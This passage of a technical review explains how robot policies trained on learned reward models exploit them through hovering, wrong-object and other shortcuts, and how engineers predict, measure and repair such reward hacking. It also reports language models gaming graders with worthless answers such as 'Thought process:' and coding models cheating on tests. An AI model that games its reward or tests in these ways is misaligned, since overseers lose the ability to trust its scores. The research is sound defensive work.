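where $\hat{r}_i$ is the model's grade and $r_i$ the correct one. The larger version of RoboReward came first with an error of 0.67, and the smaller one fourth with 0.85. GPT-5 mini was second with 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robot data and designed to estimate progress, came eleventh with 0.91.

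Two features of the test affect this ranking. The researchers who built the test also trained the top-ranked model, using data they had produced in the same way but for different tasks. GPT-5 mini helped filter the generated labels, so it may do better on those examples. On the 1,000 episodes where people had originally scored real policies, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the larger RoboReward model.

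An average error is also a poor measure of how a model grades a particular shortcut. If one episode in 50 were a hover, and the model graded every hover 5 instead of 1, the average error would rise by only $4/50 = 0.08$.

In the hovering case, a robot held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 graded that episode 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the video in detail, its description ended with the gripper lowering the toy and placing it on the towel.

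How bad this mistake is depends on what the final frame shows. The researchers call the toy "obviously hovering" in one place and call the frame ambiguous in another. A built probe avoids this kind of dispute. The engineer can record the gripper closed around the toy at a known height, film it from the side, and then score the same script with a release added.

Two more of their examples make a complete ordering test. In both, the instruction was to pull a drawer out. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a 5 to the episode in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to the episode in which the robot opened the drawer. The description of the failure again included an event that didn't happen, the fingers closing around the handle and pulling.

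Lee and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate errors, so the cases don't show how often such errors happen. They also trained a real arm on the toy task with each reward and ran 20 trials afterwards. Success rose from 5 percent to 10 percent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, to 50 percent with the larger RoboReward model, and to 75 percent with a person giving the reward. These results are consistent with the bad grades, but don't prove that credit for hovering held the arm back.

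### Perceived and true success after training

A probe is meant to predict what Schroeder and colleagues measured after training. They trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks, in simulation and on a real arm, using only a model's progress score as the reward. For each task, they compared *perceived success* with *true success*. Perceived success is the highest progress score during an episode, averaged over episodes. True success is the same calculation with the task's real reward.

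Policies trained with the paper's own model, SOLE-R1, as the reward succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini. When policies failed under GPT-5 and the Gemini models, perceived success was usually high and true success low, which is reward hacking. When they failed under SOLE-R1, both were usually low. SOLE-R1's scores correctly reflected the failure but were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn anything better from them.

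Some of the policies in the second group hovered near an object even though SOLE-R1 consistently gave them low progress scores. A hovering policy is therefore not enough to show that the reward is faulty.

The researchers also reviewed 100 executions by hand and sorted each failure by its main cause. GPT-5's most common failure (42 percent) was detecting success that had not happened, such as mistaking nearness for a grasp. Such errors made up only 9 percent of SOLE-R1's failures. Its most common failure (34 percent) was missing brief events, like a first contact or a button press.

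Another type of error was giving credit for looking close to the goal, as when a gripper is near a handle but never pulls it. This accounted for 15 percent of SOLE-R1's errors and 18 to 21 percent of the other models'. These are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show which model made this mistake most often. The 100 executions were also split among all the methods, so each had few.

According to Schroeder and colleagues, SOLE-R1's credit for nearness usually stopped at moderate progress. With a dense reward, that can still be enough to make hovering earn more than completing the task. In the earlier example, hovering at 40 percent for 16 steps earned more than a quick lift. Perceived success can miss this problem because it records only the peak. A policy that stays at 40 percent for the whole episode scores 0.4, the same as one that peaks at 40 percent for an instant.

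All of these comparisons come from the model's developers. Liang and colleagues tested it independently and got less favourable results. With a single camera, SOLE-R1's score rose at 51 percent of the steps where the task got worse, and its F1 score for falls was 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 of Gemini 3.8 Flash with shuffled frames. It did better with a second camera. Both teams may be right, because they measured different things and a model that is hard to exploit over a whole training run can still be unreliable from one second to the next.

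### Scored hacking cases on generated video

The same problem appears when the video is artificial. A *world model* generates video of what a robot would do next, and developers can train it by reinforcement learning, using a reward model to score the clips. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on two existing video rewards and looked for clips that scored well without completing the task.

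| Shortcut in the generated clip | Score |
|---|---|
| Blur, shadow or an obstruction hides physical defects | 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality (VideoAlign) |
| The robot hardly moves | 2.76 out of 5 for matching the instruction (UnifiedReward-Flex) |
| The background loses its detail | 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality (VideoAlign) |
| The motion breaks physical laws | 3.0 out of 5 for physics (UnifiedReward-Flex) |

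Without a control, such as the score for a clip of good behaviour, we can't tell whether 2.76 out of 5 is close to success or far below it. The two VideoAlign scores measure visual quality, and a clip of a robot doing nothing may well look good, so using them to reward task completion is a mistake.

Li and colleagues then built a reward that checks the evidence in several stages. One model first describes the video without seeing the instruction, and later compares its description with a fixed list of requirements. The result is a score for the task ($T$), for physical plausibility ($P$) and for visual quality ($V$), which a formula combines:

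$$R = (0.70\,T + 0.20\,P + 0.10\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P)$$

A final rule, called a gate, sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed or if the essential part of the video is impossible to verify.

The gate is needed because, without it, the generator would score slightly higher by showing a robot that stands still than by showing one that completes part of the task with major physical defects in its motion. The formula gives 0.30 to a clear, physically plausible clip in which the robot achieves nothing ($T=0$, $P=1$, $V=1$). It gives 0.29 to a clear clip of the partly completed task with those defects ($T=0.45$, $P=0.25$, $V=1$).

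The test set had 60 clips that deserved no credit. Both existing rewards gave all 60 a positive score. The new system without the gate did so for 48 or 51, depending on which vision-language model it used, and adding the gate reduced that to none or three. The system with the gate gave zero to at most one of 20 clips that showed real progress.

Counting positive scores is a cruder test than checking how the reward ranks clips. A reward that gave every failure 0.1 and every success 1 would fail on all 60 clips, although it ranks every success above every failure. The new system's results also need some caution. Li and colleagues had used the same clips to revise it through 16 versions, so the upper limit that 60 clean hovers would give doesn't apply. The labels came from an automatic process, not from people.

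## Predicting whether training would amplify the shortcut

A shortcut can spread during training even when the reward scores it below success. Training makes a robot more likely to repeat executions that score better than its usual ones, and at the start most of those fail. An arm that opens the wrong drawer may score far better than one that never gets hold of a handle, so training can make the arm open the wrong drawer more often. To predict this, an engineer needs to know how often the initial policy produces each outcome and how the reward scores it.

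### The amplification rule

Fine-tuning methods usually keep the new policy fairly close to the initial one. *KL-regularised optimisation* is an idealised version of such training. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_{\tau}\pi(\tau)\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

Here $r$ is the total reward for an execution $\tau$, and $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability that the initial policy produces that execution. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the initial one, and the temperature $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. Optimisation is weaker at higher temperatures because the policy stays closer to its starting point.

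To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\ln(\pi_\beta/\pi_0) + \beta\ln Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi_\beta$. Adding up all the executions that end in outcome $c$ gives the share of that outcome after training:

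$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{M_c}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,M_k}, \qquad M_c = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\right]$$

In words, multiply each outcome's initial share by its average exponentiated reward, then rescale so that the shares add up to 1.

When the temperature is high, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the rule simplifies to

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

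where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all executions. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average execution. Whether it scores above success doesn't matter.

### A worked example

Suppose the initial policy opens the right drawer in 17.2 percent of its runs, opens the wrong one in 14.1 percent, and fails in some other way in the remaining 68.7 percent. These starting shares come from an experiment by Luo and colleagues, but the scores that follow are invented. The reward is 0.7 for every success, 0.65 for every run that opens the wrong drawer, and 0.2 for every other failure. The temperature is 0.5.

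| Outcome | Initial share | $e^{r/0.5}$ | Product | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.172 | 4.06 | 0.697 | 31% |
| Wrong object | 0.141 | 3.67 | 0.517 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.687 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 46% |

Success and wrong-object failures both become much more common, while other failures become less common. The average score at the start is only 0.35, well below 0.65.

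If the reward instead gives wrong-object failures 0.2, the shares become 36 percent success, 11 percent wrong object and 53 percent other failures. Correcting that one score stops the shortcut from becoming more common and raises the success rate.

The same mathematics applies to language models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used it to explain why training on human preferences can make a model agree more often with a user's false belief. For a behaviour with initial share $p$, they write the change as

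$$\Delta p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average exponentiated reward with the behaviour and $m_0$ the average without it. (They use $\beta$ for the inverse of the temperature used here.) The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a behaviour the initial policy hardly ever produces will also change very little, unless its reward is extreme.

### The drawer experiment

Luo and colleagues tested the rule with full reinforcement learning on their middle-drawer task. The arm's initial policy had learned from 167 demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Each training run lasted 40 rounds of 126 episodes, after which they evaluated the trained policy from 512 fixed starting conditions.

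Five runs used Robometer's success probability as the reward, and five others used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Three more used RoboReward-8B, and three used the recipe that Robometer's developers recommend. That recipe gives the robot a penalty for each step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress, and ends the episode once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6.

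| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in every run trained on Robometer. In runs trained on the true measure, the changes ranged from −0.4 to 4.1 points. Three further runs on each reward gave similar results. The task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the reward. Training on Robometer also moved the policy about as far from its starting point as training on the true measure did, so the extra failures were not simply due to a larger change in the policy.

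A second set of runs began from a policy with some earlier training on learned rewards, and the researchers compared each execution before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, 189 other failures became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training on the true measure removed almost the same share of other failures, but turned them into successes. The shortcut grew mostly by replacing worse failures, as the rule predicts.

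The effect also appeared on hardware. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for the initial policy and 120 for each reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups is 14.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction is fairly secure but the size is uncertain. An earlier hardware trial found a gap in the same direction, but its 40 executions per policy were too few to confirm it.

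### How good accuracy hides the fault

Robometer looks accurate on this task by a common measure, the AUROC, which was 0.850 on the initial policy's 512 executions. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A score unrelated to the outcome gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

That figure pools very different failures. It is a weighted average of two AUROCs, one that compares successes with wrong-object failures and one that compares them with other failures:

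$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = w \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-w) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}$$

The weight $w$ is the fraction of all failures that are wrong-object failures. The initial policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so $w = 0.17$. Robometer ranked successes above the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, but above wrong-object failures with only 0.539, which is close to guessing:

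$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The runs that began from the partly trained policy came close to this. Over all the executions that Luo and colleagues collected there, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so Robometer ranked the shortcut above success more often than not. Of the 16 highest-scoring executions, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

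An engineer should therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each kind of failure, although even then it is a poor guide to what training will do. In a simplified version of the drawer task, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.10 with the later change in wrong-object failures. The shortcut's average score minus the overall average had a correlation of 0.80 with the same change. These figures come from only a handful of training runs, but the rule makes the reason for the difference clear, since the AUROC compares the shortcut with success and leaves out the failures that the shortcut replaces.

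Luo and colleagues also found out why Robometer made the mistake, by rescoring stored executions with the same images but a different instruction. Under "pick up the cup", every kind of outcome averaged below 0.02, so the instruction does affect the score. Under "open the top drawer", executions that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer, and so had failed the original middle-drawer task, averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. An engineer can run this test on any learned reward with recordings they already have.

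### What the shortcut competes with

The derivation assumes that training can move probability freely between executions. A real policy may be able to shift probability only between the shortcut and certain other outcomes, in which case the engineer has to compare the shortcut with those outcomes.

Luo and colleagues showed this with a task in which the arm had to stack a bright red target cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. Half of the demonstrations used to train the initial policy stacked the decoy. The policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When they swapped the two cubes in a scene with a near-red decoy, the policy kept choosing the same position about as often as before. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the target, so the right comparison is between those two outcomes.

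Robometer also tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was. Before training, the researchers predicted that training would amplify the shortcut only when a near-red decoy occupied that position in every episode.

| Placement | Decoy stacks | Target stacks | All executions | Prediction | Decoy stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
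| Near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Near-red or blue decoy in second position | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | No rise | 18% → 0% |

The three columns after the placement give Robometer's average scores before training. All three predictions held. In the placement where the shortcut spread, training on true success removed every decoy stack, so the arm could have learned the task.

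The placement with the decoy in the first position is the most informative. Decoy stacks there did not spread during training, even though they scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all executions. An engineer who compared them with that average would have wrongly predicted that they would spread.

In the placement with two decoy colours, the near-red decoy still outscored the target, but the blue decoy scored very low. Because the policy chose one position for both colours, the low scores for blue were enough to move it to the target's position in every episode. Whether training amplifies a shortcut can therefore depend on what else is in the training mix.

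Choosing the comparison group is the weakest step of the method, because it takes judgement and can reverse the prediction. Luo and colleagues chose theirs before training, based on evidence from the swapped cubes. The alternatives to hovering the gripper are mostly fumbled grasps, so the honest partial attempt is a reasonable stand-in for the group until the engineer has recordings of the initial policy.

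### Nine predictions

The researchers turned the rule into a check. They ran the initial policy once, labelled and scored every execution, and flagged the reward if wrong-object executions scored higher on average than those they competed with. They applied it to nine combinations of reward and starting policy, and its prediction held each time. Three were the stacking placements above, and two tested a repaired version of Robometer's reward, which the check correctly passed. The other four were on the drawer task:

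| Drawer study | Wrong-object score | Average score | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Robometer, partly trained policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |

Seven of the nine predictions came before training. The two exceptions are the drawer studies that used Robometer's success probability.

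The nine correct predictions are limited evidence. The four unrepaired drawer rewards all had the same fault, so always predicting a rise would have been correct for all four. The stacking placements are a harder test because the correct prediction changed while the reward model and initial policy stayed the same. All the evidence comes from one research group and two tasks.

The size of the score gap is also a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Wrong-object failures rose about as much with the recommended recipe, where the gap was only 0.07, as with Robometer's success probability, where it was 0.29. The learning algorithm rescales rewards, so a small gap on a compressed scale can have as much effect as a large one.

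Before training, an engineer can use the rule to predict little more than the direction of the change. Predicting the amount requires the temperature, which ordinary training doesn't provide. Luo and colleagues worked it out after training from how much the reward had risen. With that value, the rule predicted that Robometer training would add 9.7 points of success and 7.2 points of wrong-object failures. The measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For one control reward, the rule predicted a 33-point rise in success, but training produced a 16-point rise.

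### Strong optimisation

Strong optimisation makes the highest scores matter more relative to the average. If half of the wrong-object failures in the worked example scored 0.45 and the other half 0.85, their average would still be 0.65.

| Temperature | Success, if all wrong-object failures score 0.65 | Wrong object | Success, if they score 0.45 or 0.85 | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
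| 0.5 | 31% | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 33% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.03 | 87% | 13% | 2% | 98% |

The spread in scores among wrong-object failures hardly matters at a temperature of 0.5, but it determines the result at 0.03, because it puts a few of those failures above every success. When all wrong-object failures score 0.65, the shortcut first becomes more common and then gives way to success as optimisation gets stronger, but only very strong optimisation brings it back to its starting frequency.

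Luo and colleagues observed the bad case in a simplified version of their experiment. They used a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. They froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise patterns. When they trained the selector using the GRPO algorithm with Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures on the drawer task rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 executions in one run and from 14 to 53 in another. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. With the true outcome as the reward, the same selector reached 54 and 58 successes.

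This failure is easier to notice than the one in the main experiment because the success rate drops. In the full training runs with Robometer, wrong-object failures were already rising at the first checkpoint and kept rising as the policy moved further from its starting point, so weaker optimisation doesn't solve the problem.

The simplified experiments also included LIV, a model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. On the stacking task, training on LIV increased decoy stacks in all four runs with the blue decoy and in none with the near-red one. Training on Robometer increased them in two of five runs with the near-red decoy and in none with the blue one. A decoy that looks much like the target is a sensible first choice for a wrong-object probe, but these results are a good reason to add one that looks very different.

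### Shortcuts that are rare at the start

A rare shortcut with a very high score can stay hidden until optimisation becomes strong. Suppose the worked example has a fourth outcome that makes up 0.1 percent of executions and scores 0.9. An evaluation of 120 executions would probably contain no example of it. Its share grows to 0.3 percent at a temperature of 0.5, but to 80 percent at 0.03.

The best evidence on which rare shortcuts training finds comes from language models. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems, with a second model judging whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers mixed 14 patterns of this kind into the model's earlier training data in different amounts, so that some were common at the start and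 others rare. For each pattern they then calculated its *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{responses per step} \times \text{share of responses with the pattern} \times \text{share the judge accepts}$$

Training led to exploitation in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern that the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A probe measures only a shortcut's score, so relying on it would have meant predicting the wrong pattern half the time. For a robot, the equivalent of exposure is the number of episodes per training round, multiplied by the share that contain the shortcut and by the share of those that earn false credit.

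To be amplified, a pattern also has to do better than the policy's other answers. In one run, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had won before and predicted, wrongly, that the one with the next-highest exposure would replace it. The judge accepted that pattern 30 percent of the time, but it accepted 26 percent of all the model's answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage. Subtracting the average acceptance rate, as the amplification rule suggests, separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure alone.

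The same comparison with the average fits their finding that exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where accepted answers were rare and therefore received a large boost. On easy problems, most honest answers already passed. A robot that fails at nearly everything is like the model on hard problems, so training would reinforce a plausible-looking failure especially strongly.

It is harder to predict when a shortcut will take over than which one will. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of coding models that could cheat on their tests. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts cheated. A policy that cheated more at the start sometimes reached onset later than one that cheated less. Even with the same initial policy, onset varied with the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of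 attempts per task. More attempts per task led to earlier onset.

Their simulator uses a few smaller training runs to learn how quickly cheating spreads, then predicts its onset in a new training setup. Its median error was about 11 percent, compared with 24 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the new setup. But it needs earlier runs on the same tasks, and it tracks only behaviours people already know how to detect. Neither study involved robots, so the thresholds and timings may not carry over.

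### Planted exploits that exploration finds

If the initial policy never produces a shortcut, the rule has nothing to multiply. The robot can still discover the shortcut during real training, because each improvement in its policy takes it to new situations.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) planted exploits in standard simulated control tasks to test a method that filters out harmful training experience. In one task, Reacher, a jointed arm must bring its tip to a target that moves to a random position at the start of each 50-step episode. The normal reward consists of penalties for distance and effort, so a policy that doesn't use an exploit can never earn more than zero.

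The researchers added a bonus of 50 for keeping the arm's tip inside one small region for 15 steps in a row. The region was fixed and unrelated to the target. An arm moving at random is very unlikely to stay there that long, but the learning algorithm, TD3, consistently found the bonus once a target happened to fall inside the region.

The task itself had led the arm to the exploit. An arm that has learned to reach a target and stay there will collect the bonus by accident when the target is in the right place. The learning algorithm then receives a far larger reward than any before, for an action that also works when the target is elsewhere.

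Rare arrangements come up often enough in a long run. Reacher training lasted 200,000 steps, or 4,000 episodes. If the region covered only a thousandth of the possible target positions, the chance that at least one target would land there is

$$1 - 0.999^{4000} \approx 98\%$$

The other two planted exploits required skill. A simulated four-legged robot got a bonus when it ran fast and hit the ground hard, as if the impact had disrupted its motion sensor. A two-legged runner got a bonus when it moved fast with its front end close to the ground. Random movement rarely meets both conditions, but a policy that is learning to run comes closer to meeting them as it improves. The four-legged robot trained with the bonus ended up running worse than one trained without it.

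Opryshko and colleagues fitted a model of the reward to random movements alone, then trained policies on that model's predictions. In all three tasks, these policies did about as well on average as policies trained on the true reward, which suggests that data from the start of training contained almost no trace of the bonus. A check on the initial policy's executions would not have flagged any of the three rewards.

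A deliberately built probe can catch such a fault if someone thinks of it. The Reacher exploit suggests checking, for each candidate shortcut, whether some starting arrangement would make a real attempt at the task trigger the same cue. In the cube task, an arm reaching for a cube low in the camera's view might cover it with the gripper. If training will include such arrangements, the engineer should expect the policy to find the shortcut, even if no recording of the initial policy contains it.

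If the robot discovers the shortcut late in training, the effect depends on the shortcut's score. The robot's average score rises as it improves, so a shortcut that scores below success eventually falls below the average and becomes less frequent, but one that outscores success keeps its advantage however good the robot becomes. Lyu and colleagues saw this in several runs, where a pattern with a higher acceptance rate overtook the one that the model had exploited first. The engineer should therefore reject the reward if the shortcut outscores a real lift, even if the shortcut is rare or absent before training. If the shortcut scores between the fumbles and the lift, the engineer can start training, but should repeat the check with executions from the partly trained policy, using the new share of each behaviour and the new average score.

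## Repairing a learned reward and testing it again

A failed probe shows that the reward gave a bad behaviour too much credit, but it doesn't show why. The engineer should find the cause first, because a repair for one cause does little to fix another. For example, adding a second camera won't help if the model scores nearness to an object as a grasp.

### Finding the cause

Three checks on the existing recordings usually narrow it down.

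1. Compare the model's scores with the returns. If the hover's final score is well below the lift's but its return is not, the model is judging the behaviour correctly and the software is turning good scores into a bad reward.
2. Show a person exactly the frames and instruction that the model receives, and ask which execution succeeded. If the person can't tell, the frames don't contain the evidence.
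3. If the person can tell but the model scores the hover highly, look for the cue. Change one thing at a time, such as the instruction, the fingers or the gap. If the score falls steadily as the gripper hovers further away, the model is rewarding nearness.

| Finding | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A person can't tell the executions apart | Missing evidence | Another camera or a contact sensor |
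| A person can, but the model scores the hover highly | A cue mistaken for the outcome | Failure examples in the training data, images without the cue, or an outcome check |
| The final scores are in the right order but the returns are not | Bad conversion from score to reward | A different use of the score |

### Another camera or a contact sensor

If the gripper hides the gap between itself and the cube, more training on the same camera view won't reveal it. A side or wrist camera might, if the reward model accepts more than one view. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that compares two moments using synchronised images from several cameras, because a wrist camera can show details that the arm hides from a fixed one.

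The gripper can also provide evidence of a grasp. Many grippers report the distance between their fingers, which is 4 cm around a 4 cm cube and close to zero if they have closed on nothing. Adding a force reading rules out cases where the fingers merely rest on the cube's sides. Neither measurement identifies the object, so a wrong cube would still pass.

Tan and colleagues also describe an optional check for scenes unlike the training data, where a reward model may give a high score for no good reason. Their model estimates progress twice, once by comparing the current state with the start ($\Phi_F$) and once by comparing it with the goal ($\Phi_B$). The two estimates tend to agree in familiar states and diverge in unfamiliar ones. The software turns the disagreement into a weight:

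$$\Delta = \frac{|\Phi_B - \Phi_F|}{\bar\Phi + \epsilon}, \qquad w = e^{-\alpha\Delta^2}$$

Here $\bar\Phi$ is the mean of the two estimates, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the check is. Each update to the recorded progress is multiplied by $w$. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.2, $\Delta$ is about 1, and with $\alpha = 2$ the update shrinks to 14 percent of its normal size.

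This weighting catches disagreement between the two estimates, but not a mistake they share. If both estimates are 0.9 for a hover, the weight is 1 and the hover gets full credit. A low weight also leaves the previous progress almost unchanged, so an arm that drops the cube out of view might keep its earlier credit. The slipped-grasp control tests whether this happens.

### Showing the model failures

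When the evidence is visible but the model misreads it, the training data is a likely cause. Tian and colleagues argue for training on bad behaviour in their position paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*. They tested three reward models on videos from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies without knowing which is which and score each execution from 0 to 100. The models were Robo-Dopamine; ReWiND, which learns from successes and from altered copies of them that stand in for failures; and GVL, which prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5.

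For every pair of executions with different human scores, the researchers checked whether each model's summed reward ranked the two in the same order as the human scores did. The models ranked 72 to 77 percent of pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52 to 62 percent on tool-use tasks. Guessing would get 50 percent. In a video from the researchers' own lab, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising the reward.

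Some of the disagreement may come from adding up the rewards, which can favour a long failure over a quick success.

Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of typical failures helped little or not at all, so an engineer who only adds "hovering is not grasping" to the prompt should expect little improvement. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks. Adding a reward for each moment of the failed execution improved it by about 10 percent, even on pouring and tool use. To get those rewards, they queried GVL ten times about a pair of executions and kept a set of rewards that ranked the two executions the same way the human evaluator had. The descriptions came from feedback on the same tasks that the researchers evaluated, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

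They also answer several objections. One is that general-purpose models have already been trained on many failures found online. They reply that few of those examples show robots or include a human judgement of how bad the behaviour was. Another objection is that a model could report its uncertainty instead of learning from failures. They reply that successes alone can't show how often the model wrongly credits a failure.

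A third objection is that learned rewards fail because they lack evidence such as touch and force. Tian and colleagues answer that people judge these behaviours accurately without such signals. An engineer can settle the question for a single failed probe by showing the frames to a person. A fourth objection is that engineers should use explicit rules that software can verify. Tian and colleagues accept that rules could complement learned rewards, but note that rules have been hard to extend to the full variety of the real world.

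Data other than failures matters too. Schroeder and colleagues found that reward hacking also increased when they left out general training in spatial and temporal reasoning.

### Making failures in simulation

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) generate failures in a simulator. Their software plans a normal pick-and-place movement and then spoils one part of it. It shifts the grasp target to make the gripper miss, adds random rotations during carrying to make the object fall, or turns off collision avoidance to cause collisions. The progress label for these failures rises until the mistake and then declines.

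A spoiled grasp sometimes succeeds, so the software checks every recording. It keeps a recording of a miss only if the object hardly moved or turned, and a recording of a fall only if the arm first held the object clearly above the table.

The model trained on the full dataset of 26,579 episodes from simulated and real robots had an average error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the failures were left out of training, the error was 0.131. The best existing model in the comparison, RoboReward-8B, had an error of 0.230. However, the test used the researchers' own labels, so a model that scores partial progress differently could rank every execution correctly and still have a large error. On DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, the new model's error was 0.259, more than three times its overall error.

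None of the simulated failure types is a gripper waiting beside an object. Liang and colleagues point out that a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failed ending its negative examples cover, so an engineer with a hover problem should add hovers to those examples. Tan and colleagues train their model on some pairs of frames with almost no change in progress, which they label as zero change. The engineer could label pairs from a long hover the same way, which would teach the model that waiting near the cube earns no further reward.

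### Putting the other objects back

For wrong-object failures, Luo and colleagues found a repair that needs no new labels and no retraining of the reward model. They call it a *re-rendered reward*. It removes the credit that a robot gets for moving an object the instruction doesn't name:

1. Run the episode in simulation as usual, then copy the simulator's state.
2. In the copy, return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. Leave the robot and the named objects where they are.
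3. Render the reward camera's frames again from the altered copy.
4. Score the new frames with the same reward model and the same instruction, and use that score for training.

If the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show the upper drawer back where it started. The middle drawer never moved, so the frames show no progress to reward.

| Drawer task | Robometer | Re-rendered Robometer | True drawer opening |
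|---|---|---|---|
| Change in success, simulation | +10.2 points | +14.1 | +13.9 |
| Change in wrong-object failures, simulation | +10.9 points | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Success on the real arm | 17.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Wrong-object failures on the real arm | 24.2% | 10.8% | 10.0% |

The increase of 1.9 points has a margin of error of 3.7, so the true increase may be zero. Before training, the repair had lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The repair also worked on the stacking task, in the placement where ordinary Robometer training had spread the shortcut. The rate of stacking with the decoy dropped from 20 percent to zero, and the success rate rose from 19 to 82 percent.

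On the real arm, the wrong-object failure rate was 13.3 points lower than after ordinary Robometer training, with a margin of 10 points. The researchers ran these trials after the others instead of alternating between policies, so a change in the setup could have contributed to the difference.

Rendering the unchanged scene a second time still led to more wrong-object failures, which confirms that the reset made the difference. Two simpler repairs failed. The first subtracted the score for the wrong-drawer instruction from the score for the correct one, but the result ranked wrong-object failures above successes. The second set the reward to zero whenever an object the instruction didn't name moved, but successful executions often nudged a neighbouring drawer and so lost their reward too.

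The repair needs a list of the objects each instruction names and a simulator that can restore object positions. A real kitchen can't be reset this way after every attempt, which is why the real arm used policies trained in simulation. The repair also requires that the task not involve moving an unnamed object. If the arm has to remove a lid to reach the cube, the reset puts the lid back over the cube.

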